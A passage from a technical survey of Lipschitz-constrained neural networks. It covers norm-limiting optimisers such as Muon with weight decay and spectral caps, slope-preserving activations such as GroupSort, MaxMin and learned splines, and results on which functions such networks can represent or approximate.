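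This reasoning has a gap because it uses the gradient only at values that the original layer produces. For example, suppose a network with two inputs applies the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, then absolute values, then a clockwise rotation by 22.5 degrees, then absolute values again, and finally the output weights $(0.924, 0.383)$. It computes $|x_1|$, whose gradient has length one almost everywhere. Replacing the first matrix with the identity changes the output at $(0, 1)$ from 0 to 0.71, because the later layers now receive values that they never received before. The network computes $|x_1|$ again if the rotation is also replaced with the identity and the output weights with $(1, 0)$.

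The theorem is no reason to prefer orthonormal weights for the many useful functions that are flat in places. In Anil and colleagues' MNIST comparison, Björck orthonormalisation and spectral normalisation both had a test error of 1.54% with ReLU. With GroupSort in pairs, their errors were 1.25% and 1.26% respectively. Orthonormal weights were clearly better for estimating Wasserstein distances, which requires full slope.

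### How Muon and weight decay limit the norm

The methods so far correct a matrix regardless of how the optimiser changed it. A different approach is to control the changes. Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages recent gradients into a matrix $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and takes a step in the direction $UV^{\top}$, which has the same singular vectors but singular values of one. It approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few iterations of a polynomial like Björck's. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the update is

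$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda\eta)W_t - \eta\, UV^{\top}.$$

The step has spectral norm $\eta$, so by the triangle inequality the norm of the weights rises by at most $\eta$ after the decay. Newhouse and colleagues find the largest sustainable norm $w$ by assuming that every step pushes in the worst direction and asking when growth and decay cancel:

$$w = w(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda\eta w = \eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

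It is the same kind of balance as with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, except that the force pushing the norm up now has a known maximum. Subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides of the inequality also shows what happens away from the balance point:

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2 - \frac1\lambda \le (1 - \lambda\eta)\left(\|W_t\|_2 - \frac1\lambda\right).$$

For $\lambda\eta < 1$, weights that start within the limit stay there, and any excess is multiplied by at most $1 - \lambda\eta$ at every step. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions and a decreasing learning rate, Muon with weight decay converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to $\|W\|_2 \le 1/\lambda$.

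The same result also follows geometrically, because Muon's update is a weighted average of $W_t$ and $-UV^{\top}/\lambda$, a matrix on the boundary of the permitted set, and an average of two permitted matrices is permitted. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that Sfyraki and Wang identified this as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step finds the permitted matrix that would lower the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies this reading to any norm, and treats weight decay as the true step size and the nominal step size as setting only the radius of the permitted set. For a row-sum limit, the target matrix would have one nonzero entry per row, at the position of the row's largest gradient entry.

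AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, has no comparable limit, because it scales the step for each weight separately. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix moves by $\eta$ in the same direction, the step has spectral norm $1{,}000\,\eta$.

The limit $1/\lambda$ is useful for certification only if $\lambda$ is large. A 1-Lipschitz layer needs $\lambda = 1$, but language models are commonly trained with $\lambda = 0.1$, which permits a norm of 10 per matrix. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow for an error $\varepsilon$ in Muon's approximation of $UV^{\top}$, which raises the limit to $(1 + \varepsilon)/\lambda$. Their experiments used $\lambda = 0.0005$, so each matrix could have a norm of 2,000. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Muon withstood attacks in all three of the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms on 39.3% of images, compared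 with 40.4% for plain gradient descent with momentum and 36.5% for AdamW. The limit is too loose to explain the difference from AdamW, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a tight certificate.

### Capping the large singular values

Weight decay shrinks all singular values, including those far below the limit $\sigma_{\max}$. Newhouse and colleagues instead aim to replace each singular value $\sigma$ with $\min(\sigma_{\max}, \sigma)$. A full singular value decomposition would do this exactly but is slow on graphics processors, so they approximate the replacement with polynomials. They use only odd powers because these act on each singular value separately and need only matrix multiplications.

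Their soft cap applies $x - \alpha x^3$ and then $x + \alpha x^3$ to the matrix, where $x^3$ stands for $WW^{\top}W$. The cubic terms cancel in the combination, leaving

$$x - 3\alpha^2x^5 + 3\alpha^3x^7 - \alpha^4x^9.$$

Small singular values therefore barely change. The strength $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate. After weight decay and a worst-case Muon step, a singular value at the limit becomes $k = \sigma_{\max}(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta$, and the method uses the smallest $\alpha$ that brings $k$ back to $\sigma_{\max}$. Finding $\alpha$ requires solving a fourth-degree equation. With a limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, $k$ is 1.1 and $\alpha$ is about 0.159. The cap then lowers 1.1 to 1 but 0.5 only to 0.498, whereas spectral normalisation would lower 0.5 to 0.455. Newhouse and colleagues prove that the cap keeps the norm within the limit at every step, provided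 that Muon's updates stay within their own bound.

The hard cap starts from the identity $\min(\beta, \sigma) = \tfrac12(\beta + \sigma - |\beta - \sigma|)$ and computes the absolute value with the same $UV^{\top}$ operation that Muon uses. It approximates the ideal cap more closely, but its error does not shrink with the learning rate, so errors can accumulate late in training, when the steps are tiny.

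A third method, the spectral hammer, finds the largest singular value by power iteration and sets it to $\sigma_{\max}$. It can fail when one update raises several singular values above the limit, since it lowers only one of them. This happens easily with Muon, whose updates change all singular directions equally. The hammer is better suited to AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate in a few directions, but it still doesn't guarantee that the weights stay within the limit.

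### Seven methods compared

Newhouse and colleagues compared these three methods with weight decay, the penalty on the largest singular value, spectral normalisation and orthonormalisation. They trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers with two million parameters each on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser, the learning rate and the strength of the constraint. For each run they recorded the loss on held-out data and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

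They measured vectors by root mean square, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. If a layer has $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, limiting its operator norm to one in this measure limits its spectral norm to $\sqrt{d_{out}/d_{in}}$. For square matrices, the two norms are equal.

With Muon instead of AdamW, both weight decay and spectral normalisation reached the same loss with a lower Lipschitz bound. With AdamW, the hammer was the only competitive method. With Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps gave the best trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound on CIFAR-10. Only these three came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with weight decay while having a lower bound; the others came within four. The hammer exceeded its target for most of training, and the penalty had no preset target.

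Two networks, one trained using Muon with the soft cap and the other using AdamW with weight decay, both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8 respectively, and the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly as adversarial perturbations grew. Because both the optimiser and the constraint differ, the comparison does not separate their effects. The accuracy is low for CIFAR-10 because the networks have no convolutions.

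### Transformers with enforced bounds

Constraining the matrices of a standard transformer would not bound its Lipschitz constant, because of its skip connections, normalisation and attention. Newhouse and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture. Each of the $N$ residual connections computes $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N g(x)$, an average weighted heavily towards the input. Attention divides its scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ and multiplies its output by $\tfrac13$. These changes make it 1-Lipschitz if its matrices have norm one and its input tokens have root mean square at most one. They also divided GELU by its largest slope and removed layer normalisation.

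Their bound for the whole transformer comes from two passes over the layers. The first bounds how large the tokens can become after each layer. The second uses these sizes to bound each attention layer and combines the results, multiplying along the sequence of layers and adding across skip connections. (Their formula for the fully connected blocks divides by GELU's largest slope a second time, which makes the smallest bounds a few per cent too low.)

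A transformer trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time reached 60% validation accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, and loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline used a different optimiser and may not be well tuned.

The larger test trained a 145-million-parameter model on ordinary internet text, following a benchmark in which people compete to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

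| Model | Limit per matrix | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark baseline | none | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
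| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline therefore required a limit of 16 per matrix and training on four times as much text. The resulting Lipschitz bound was $10^{264}$, which is useless as a guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues also used Muon to retrain LipsFormer, an earlier design that does not constrain its matrices during training. It reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of $10^{130}$.

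The exponents are so large because the bounds compound. With a limit of 8 and 24 residual connections, the bound on token size can grow by a factor of up to $\frac{23}{24} + \frac{64}{24} \approx 3.6$ at each connection. The bound on attention grows with the square of the token size, and the calculation multiplies these bounds together, so the exponent of the total grows roughly with the square of the depth.

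The true Lipschitz constants may be far smaller than these bounds. The model with the bound of $10^{264}$ had no activation above 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, far below the sizes that the calculation allows for. Small activations on ordinary text do not rule out high sensitivity on other inputs. But they may still help in practice, since the constrained models trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture diverged when Newhouse and colleagues removed the weight limits.

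### Optimisers built around a norm limit

Later work has mostly focused on this stability in large language models rather than on certificates. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, hold the spectral norm of every hidden matrix at a fixed radius $R$ instead of only capping it. Their optimiser considers steps of spectral norm one that leave $\sigma_1$ unchanged to first order, and chooses the one that best follows the gradient. It then rescales the matrix to correct the small remaining drift in its norm. Every update requires a numerical search for the step, and each trial in the search repeats Muon's $UV^{\top}$ calculation.

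In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the new optimiser reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps than AdamW, and Muon reached it in 12% fewer. Each step took 11% longer than Muon's, so the reported timings imply that the new optimiser would need about 92% of AdamW's training time to reach that loss, and Muon about 90%. A simpler version, which runs Muon and rescales each matrix to the chosen spectral norm, took only 1% longer per step than Muon. It averaged 56.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the full method and 55.3% for Muon. The learning rate was the best one for AdamW, which may have held back the other methods.

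These models keep ordinary skip connections and normalisation layers, so fixing each matrix's norm does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the best radius was also about twice the value that preserves root mean square.

*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) proposes keeping the norm at a target $S$ without rescaling. Its updates don't change the top singular direction, and the step is small enough ($\eta S \le S - \sigma_2$) that the second singular value can't exceed the first. The permitted step therefore shrinks to zero as $\sigma_2$ approaches $S$, which makes the method incompatible with orthonormal weights, whose singular values are all equal.

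Other variants constrain a different norm. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes MuonH, which rescales the matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm after each step, and NuMuon, which limits the sum of the singular values to encourage low-rank matrices. The spectral norm never exceeds either quantity, so both methods also limit it, though usually more loosely than a direct constraint would.

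Sparrow, the most recent of these optimisers, adds a second limit for SwiGLU, a layer common in current language models for which a spectral limit is not the natural one. SwiGLU multiplies two linear functions of the input entry by entry, after passing one of them through an activation. When the input changes, the change in one factor is multiplied by the size of the other. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, bounds the change using the spectral norm and the size of each entry using the largest Euclidean row length, $\|W\|_{2\to\infty}$. Sparrow therefore limits both norms for the two matrices, which hold 44% of the parameters outside the embeddings in a standard transformer. Because no row can be longer than the spectral norm, the row limit matters only when it is tighter than the spectral limit.

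Pethick's application, a recurrent-depth model, does need a Lipschitz bound. Such a model applies the same block many times to a hidden state, and a common design feeds the encoded question back in at every round. Pethick shows that this amounts to averaging the block's output with the encoded question, so the repetition converges if the block's Lipschitz constant is below 2. If the weight on the question gradually fades, the state converges to a fixed point of the block itself, but the proof then requires the block to be 1-Lipschitz. Pethick reports that Sparrow also trains a small language model faster than Muon, with or without the repeated block.

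### Cost, exactness and usual failures

The table compares the main methods for one $n \times n$ matrix. A matrix–vector product takes about $n^2$ multiplications, and a product of two matrices takes about $n^3$ by the standard method.

| Method | Extra work per step | Does the limit hold? | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on σ₁ | a few matrix–vector products | no | the norm settles wherever the penalty and the data balance |
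| Spectral normalisation | two matrix–vector products | nearly; the norm can be slightly too high | small singular values shrink along with the largest |
| Parseval update | two matrix products | not reliably | the weights are still far from orthonormal when training stops |
| Björck orthonormalisation | two matrix products per iteration | yes, after initial scaling | slow in wide layers; too few iterations lose slope |
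| Cayley transform | one matrix inverse | yes, up to rounding | slow in wide layers; no reflections |
| Almost-orthogonal rescaling | one matrix product | yes | the layer is too flat if its columns overlap |
| Soft cap with Muon | four matrix products | yes, if the updates respect their bound | the norm drifts below the limit when updates are not worst-case |
| Muon with weight decay λ | almost none beyond Muon itself | yes, at about 1/λ | the usual values of λ make the limit too loose for a certificate |

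## Choosing an activation function that preserves slope

If an activation flattens part of the signal in an ordinary network, later weights can grow to compensate, but norm-constrained weights cannot. ReLU has slope zero for negative inputs, so a constrained ReLU network is often much flatter than its Lipschitz limit allows, and it cannot represent some very simple 1-Lipschitz functions. Activations that sort, fold or reflect their inputs avoid this problem because they preserve slope.

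### Lost slope cannot be regained

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a single-output network by starting from the output weights and multiplying in turn by the slopes of each activation and the transpose of each weight matrix. If inputs are measured in the p-norm, the network's local slope is the p\*-norm of this gradient. By the transpose rule, multiplying by the transpose of a matrix with $\|W\|_p \le 1$ cannot increase that norm. Nor can a component-wise 1-Lipschitz activation, because it multiplies each entry by a number between −1 and 1. Since the norm cannot grow between the output and the input, the network has slope one at a given input only if every layer preserves the norm there. Anil and colleagues call this property gradient norm preservation.

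ReLU leaves a gradient entry unchanged if its unit is active and sets it to zero otherwise. If the gradient is spread evenly over a layer and half the units are inactive, its Euclidean length falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Ten such layers reduce it by a factor of 32. In an unconstrained network, weight matrices that stretch the relevant directions by $\sqrt2$ would offset this shrinkage.

### Why constrained ReLU layers cannot represent |x|

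The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and an ordinary ReLU network computes it with two hidden units, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first weight matrix is the column $(1, -1)^{\top}$, with norm $2^{1/p}$. The second is the row $(1, 1)$, with norm $2^{1/p^{\ast}}$. Dividing each matrix by its norm divides the function by

$$2^{1/p} \cdot 2^{1/p^{\ast}} = 2,$$

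so the constrained network computes $|x|/2$, whichever norm we choose.

More hidden units do not help. A ReLU unit with input weight $w_i$ and output weight $u_i$ changes the slope of the function by $|u_i w_i|$ at the point where it switches on or off. By Hölder's inequality,

$$\sum_i |u_i w_i| \le \|u\|_{p^{\ast}} \, \|w\|_p \le 1,$$

while the slope of $|x|$ changes by 2 at zero. Neumayer and colleagues prove the general version: with one hidden layer and norm-constrained weights, the slope changes of a function of one variable add up to at most those of a single activation.

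Adding layers does not help either. For the 2-norm, this follows from a theorem by Anil and colleagues. Suppose a single-output network has weight matrices with spectral norm at most one and component-wise activations that are 1-Lipschitz and monotonic. If its gradient has Euclidean length one almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

The proof works backwards from the output. Let $u$ be the output weights and let $s_i$, between 0 and 1, be the slope of the last activation at unit $i$. The gradient must still have length one after passing through this activation, and $u$ has length at most one, so

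$$\sum_i (1 - s_i^2)\,u_i^2 = \|u\|_2^2 - \|(s_1 u_1, s_2 u_2, \dots)\|_2^2 \le 0.$$

No term in the sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit with a nonzero output weight therefore has slope one at almost every input. A ReLU unit with this property is always active and passes its input through unchanged. The last two affine layers then merge into one whose norm is still at most one, and repeating the argument removes the remaining activations. Since $|x|$ has slope of magnitude one almost everywhere but is not linear, no norm-constrained ReLU network can compute it.

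The limitation in this proof no longer applies if the activation need not be monotonic. The condition $s_i^2 = 1$ then allows a slope of −1 as well as 1, so the absolute value is a permitted activation.

Many useful functions do not have full slope everywhere, so this theorem does not apply to them. For these functions, Neumayer and colleagues consider piecewise-linear activations whose slope is exactly one on a single interval and smaller than one in absolute value elsewhere. Examples are ReLU and leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. For every $p > 1$, a single-output network with such an activation and $p$-norm-constrained weights has at most one affine piece with full slope.

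Their proof proceeds by induction on the number of layers. Let $v$ be the gradient with respect to the first hidden layer on the one piece where, by assumption, the later layers can have full slope. On any other piece of the whole network that uses the same $v$, some unit with $v_l \ne 0$ must lie outside the interval of slope one. The first activation then multiplies $v_l$ by a number smaller than one in absolute value and enlarges no other entry, which turns $v$ into some $\tilde v$ with

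$$\|W_1^{\top} \tilde v\|_{p^{\ast}} \le \|\tilde v\|_{p^{\ast}} < \|v\|_{p^{\ast}} \le 1.$$

The argument depends on the strict inequality in the middle, which holds because every entry contributes to the p\*-norm when p\* is finite. For $p = 1$, the p\*-norm is the largest absolute entry, so shrinking one entry may leave the norm unchanged. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ satisfies the weight limits for $p = 1$ and has full slope on three of its four pieces, where its gradients are $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

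Even so, the network cannot represent $|x|$ for $p = 1$ either. With a single input, the derivatives of the hidden units with respect to that input have a 1-norm of at most one in the first layer. As we move forward through the layers, this norm falls whenever a unit that responds to the input switches off.

The result for $p > 1$ also excludes the triangular hat function, which rises with slope 1 and falls with slope −1. It excludes soft thresholding too, a standard denoising step that sets small values to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by a fixed amount. Soft thresholding has slope 1 on both outer pieces, but a constrained ReLU network can reproduce only one of them at full slope. The result covers only exact representation, so it does not settle whether a constrained network can approximate these functions arbitrarily closely.

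### What constrained ReLU networks do instead

Training can keep more slope by making ReLU units active more often, but a unit that is always active adds no nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues measured how often each unit in MNIST classifiers was active on the training images. Without a Lipschitz limit, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the images. Tighter limits raised the share of frequently active units, and in the worst case about 10% of the units were active on every image. The researchers do not know how much this reduces the range of functions that the network can learn.

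They also trained a ReLU and a GroupSort classifier with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz limit of 10. The largest slope they observed in the ReLU network was closer to 8 than to 10. The singular values of its Jacobian were between 4 and 8, while those of the GroupSort network were between 9 and 10. The GroupSort network thus had almost the maximum permitted slope in every direction that affected the outputs.

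### Sorting, folding and reflecting

GroupSort splits the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it turns $(3, -1, 2, 5)$ into $(-1, 3, 2, 5)$. As long as the order within each group stays the same, this is a fixed reordering of the coordinates, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix. Reordering a gradient's entries doesn't change any of its p-norms. The activation is still nonlinear because the permutation depends on the input.

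MaxMin, the version with groups of two, computes $|x|$ using the same layout that gave only $|x|/2$ with ReLU. The first layer produces $2^{-1/p}(x, -x)$, and MaxMin sorts the two values. The output layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and multiplies the difference by $2^{-1/p^{\ast}}$. Both weight matrices have norm one, and the result is exactly $|x|$. ReLU would replace the smaller value with zero and lose half of the difference. MaxMin can also reproduce ReLU, because if one unit of a pair is $x$ and the other is always zero, the larger value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

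Maxout, an older activation, keeps only the largest value in each group. Under an ∞-norm constraint, this is enough to compute $|x|$, because the first layer can output $(x, -x)$ without scaling. Under a 2-norm constraint, the first layer must divide both values by $\sqrt2$, so the same network outputs only $|x|/\sqrt2$.

Group size affects how compactly a network can represent a function, but not which functions it can represent. Anil and colleagues show that layers of MaxMin can sort a whole vector by repeatedly comparing neighbours, with only permutation matrices as weights. Conversely, a full sort acts like MaxMin if the biases first shift each pair of units into its own range of values, so that the sort never swaps values from different pairs.

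Under the spectral norm, MaxMin needs nothing more than an absolute value and two rotations. Take a pair $(a, b)$ and rotate it clockwise by 45 degrees, which gives

$$\left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{b - a}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Replace the second coordinate by its absolute value and rotate back. The result is

$$\left(\frac{a + b - |a - b|}{2},\; \frac{a + b + |a - b|}{2}\right) = (\min(a, b),\, \max(a, b)).$$

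For $(3, 1)$, the steps give $(2.83, -1.41)$, then $(2.83, 1.41)$ and finally $(1, 3)$. The absolute value folds the plane along an axis, and the rotations move the fold to the line $a = b$. The construction depends on the 2-norm. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, each rotation matrix has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the two norms is 2, twice the limit.

Householder activations, which Singla, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2022, make the direction of the fold adjustable. For a unit vector $v$,

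$$\sigma_v(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } v^{\top} z > 0, \\ z - 2(v^{\top} z)\,v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second case reflects $z$ in the line or plane perpendicular to $v$. The two formulas agree on the boundary, where $v^{\top} z = 0$, so the function is continuous. Both Jacobians are orthogonal and therefore preserve Euclidean length. In practice, each pair of units has its own learned vector $v$. The choice $v = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$ sorts the pair, while $v = (1, 0)$ takes the absolute value of its first entry. Most other reflections do not preserve the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, so sorting is the safer choice for those norms.

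### Learning the shape of the activation

A linear spline is a continuous function made of straight pieces, applied to one unit at a time. It is 1-Lipschitz if every piece has a slope between −1 and 1. Unlike ReLU, it can have several pieces with slope 1 or −1. Neumayer and colleagues recommend learning a spline for each unit, and prove that three pieces are enough to match any other component-wise 1-Lipschitz activation, given enough layers. They also point out that the rotation construction turns every MaxMin network with spectral-norm limits into a spline network, but they know of no result in the opposite direction.

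*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical way to train these splines. The method stores the spline's values $c_1, c_2, \dots$ at evenly spaced points a distance $T$ apart, so the slope of each piece is $(c_{k+1} - c_k)/T$. Every forward pass computes the differences between neighbouring values, clips each one to the range from $-T$ to $T$, and adds them up again to get the new spline, which is then shifted to keep the average of its values unchanged. An earlier method divided the whole spline by its steepest slope, so one steep piece flattened all the others, much as one large column shrinks the others when we rescale a whole matrix. The new method, together with a learned horizontal and vertical scale for each spline, gave much lower errors in the paper's tests.

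The stored splines have up to 100 pieces, more than most units need. A penalty on the total change in slope encourages neighbouring pieces to merge.

Ducotterd and colleagues also prove that four other activations (absolute value, GroupSort, Householder and parametric ReLU) give networks that represent the same set of functions on any bounded region under the spectral norm. Parametric ReLU learns its slope for negative inputs, which here must stay between −1 and 1. Because the four are equally expressive, any differences among them in experiments must come from the network's size or training. ReLU networks represent only a subset of the functions that these four can represent.

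### Tests that require full slope

To compare activations, Anil and colleagues built pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is 1 and whose best critic is known. In one dimension, the first distribution is a single point at 0 and the second is split equally between −1 and 1, so the best critic is $|x|$ up to sign. In higher dimensions, the second distribution is uniform on the unit sphere, and the best critic is a cone with slope 1. They trained spectral-norm-constrained networks to maximise the difference in average output between the two distributions, which can be at most 1.

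| Depth | Inputs | ReLU | Maxout | MaxMin | Full sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 512 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

ReLU reached about half the optimum, and four more layers raised its score by at most 0.09. MaxMin gained more from depth, which is expected if it needs several layers to do what a full sort does in one. But full sorting is often harder to train. On MNIST with Björck orthonormalisation, its test error was 2.06%, well above MaxMin's.

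In a two-dimensional test with three cones side by side, the ReLU critics were too flat and also had the wrong shape. Multiplying the output can correct a critic that is too flat by a constant factor, but it cannot correct the shape. Allowing a larger Lipschitz constant would not correct the shape either, because the best critics for different constants differ only in scale.

Anil and colleagues then trained GANs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and froze the generators. They trained new 1-Lipschitz networks, with three layers of 720 units, to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on this distance, so apart from sampling error, a higher estimate is better.

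| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalisation | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Maxout | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

The weight constraint mattered about as much as the activation. On MNIST, ReLU with orthonormal weights and MaxMin with spectral normalisation gave similar distance estimates, 1.40 and 1.36, while MaxMin with orthonormal weights reached 2.16. An activation that preserves the gradient is of limited use if the weight matrices shrink it. The true distances are unknown, so even the highest estimates may be well below them.

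Preserving slope matters less for classification. With row-sum limits on the weight matrices, ReLU and MaxMin had almost the same MNIST test error, 2.25% and 2.28%, and maxout had the lowest, 1.98%. Anil and colleagues tried Lipschitz constants from 0.1 to 100 for these classifiers, so a looser limit may have made up for the slope that ReLU lost. In an unconstrained wide residual network on CIFAR-10, ReLU was slightly more accurate than MaxMin, at 95.29% against 94.57%. MaxMin's advantage over ReLU therefore depends on a tight Lipschitz limit.

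### Learned splines against fixed activations

Ducotterd and colleagues compared six activations in networks that were 1-Lipschitz in the 2-norm, and the table shows four of their tests. The first is again a Wasserstein estimate for a GAN trained on MNIST, using seven-layer critics with orthonormal weights. The other three measure image quality in decibels, where one decibel more means about 21% less mean squared error. In the denoising test, the networks removed weak noise from photographs. The last two tests used the trained denoisers in a plug-and-play algorithm to reconstruct knee scans from a quarter of the usual magnetic resonance (MRI) measurements, and abdominal scans from simulated X-ray tomography (CT).

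| Activation | Wasserstein estimate | Denoising | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.960 | 36.10 | 29.97 | 36.94 |
| Absolute value | 1.406 | 36.58 | 30.61 | 37.15 |
| Parametric ReLU | 1.437 | 36.58 | 30.58 | 37.18 |
| MaxMin | 1.436 | 36.54 | not tested | not tested |
| Householder | 1.440 | 36.47 | 30.55 | 36.94 |
| Learned spline | 1.439 | 36.86 | 31.54 | 38.19 |

On the Wasserstein task, all the activations except ReLU performed about equally well, in line with the theorem on equal expressive power. In image reconstruction, the splines gave better results than the other activations on every test image. Ducotterd and colleagues left MaxMin out of these two tests because sorting made it too slow to tune.

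The spline denoisers had 64 channels per layer and the others had 68, to compensate for the splines' extra parameters, so the number of parameters does not explain the advantage. With the mild slope-change penalty used for reconstruction, the splines had on average only 1.2 to 1.4 pieces, so most units were linear. Yet each of these networks also contained at least one spline with three or more pieces, which ReLU and the absolute value cannot represent. A denoiser should leave most of the image unchanged, so it may benefit from having many linear units and a few strongly nonlinear ones. The splines began training as the identity and parametric ReLU began as the absolute value, which may account for part of the gap between those two.

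### What the strongest recent classifiers use

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes MaxMin as the commonly used activation in 1-Lipschitz classifiers. Its own network uses a simpler activation that takes the absolute value of a fixed share $\beta$ of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, applying a suitable orthogonal matrix before this activation and its transpose afterwards gives MaxMin. Neighbouring orthogonal weights can absorb both matrices, so a network with such weights can represent the same functions with either activation. The simpler activation needs no comparison between channels, and $\beta$ controls how nonlinear the network is.

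Without extra training images, the 256-million-parameter version of LipNeXt correctly classified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images with a proof that no perturbation of Euclidean length up to 36/255 could change the answer. The best earlier network in the comparison, BRONet from 2025, reached 70.6%. The networks differ in size and in the design of their linear layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the activation.

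ReLU is also still used in some current residual layers, such as CPL and SLL. Brau and colleagues give the CPL layer as the downhill step described earlier for skip connections, $x - \tau W^{\top} \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, with $\tau$ at its largest permitted value. If $W$ has a single row and $b = 0$, the layer reflects $x$ when its unit is active and otherwise leaves $x$ unchanged. This is exactly a Householder activation, and with the row $(1, -1)$ it sorts two numbers. When ReLU outputs zero here, the skip connection still carries the whole signal, so no slope is lost.

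When $W$ has several rows, the layer preserves every length only if $W$ stretches the active directions equally. Hu and colleagues note that CPL and SLL layers may start far from orthogonal but become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. In a comparison with generated images added to the CIFAR-10 training data, a network of SLL layers reached 76.8% at the same perturbation size, while a LipNeXt model about three times as large reached 79.2%.

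## Which functions norm-constrained networks can approximate

No constrained ReLU network computes $|x|$ exactly, but a close approximation is enough in practice, since a critic that is off by a millionth is as useful as a perfect one. A family of networks approximates a function $f$ on a bounded region if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it contains a network whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ at every $x$ in the region. The family is universal if it approximates every 1-Lipschitz function. A theorem from November 2026 shows that networks with component-wise activations and weight matrices of norm at most one are universal in the 2-norm. They are not universal in the ∞-norm, but networks with sorting activations are.

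### Limiting the function instead of the weights

The classical universal approximation theorems cover all continuous functions but put no limit on the weights, and the networks they construct typically have large Lipschitz constants. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is a milder restriction than constraining each weight matrix. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions on the activation, $L$-Lipschitz networks with one hidden layer can approximate every $L$-Lipschitz function on bounded sets.

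Neumayer and colleagues give a construction for single-output ReLU networks that works for every $p$. Take samples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a 1-Lipschitz function. For each pair of samples, Hölder's inequality supplies an affine function $g_{ij}$ that passes through both points and is itself 1-Lipschitz. Then the function

$$g(x) = \min_i \max_j g_{ij}(x)$$

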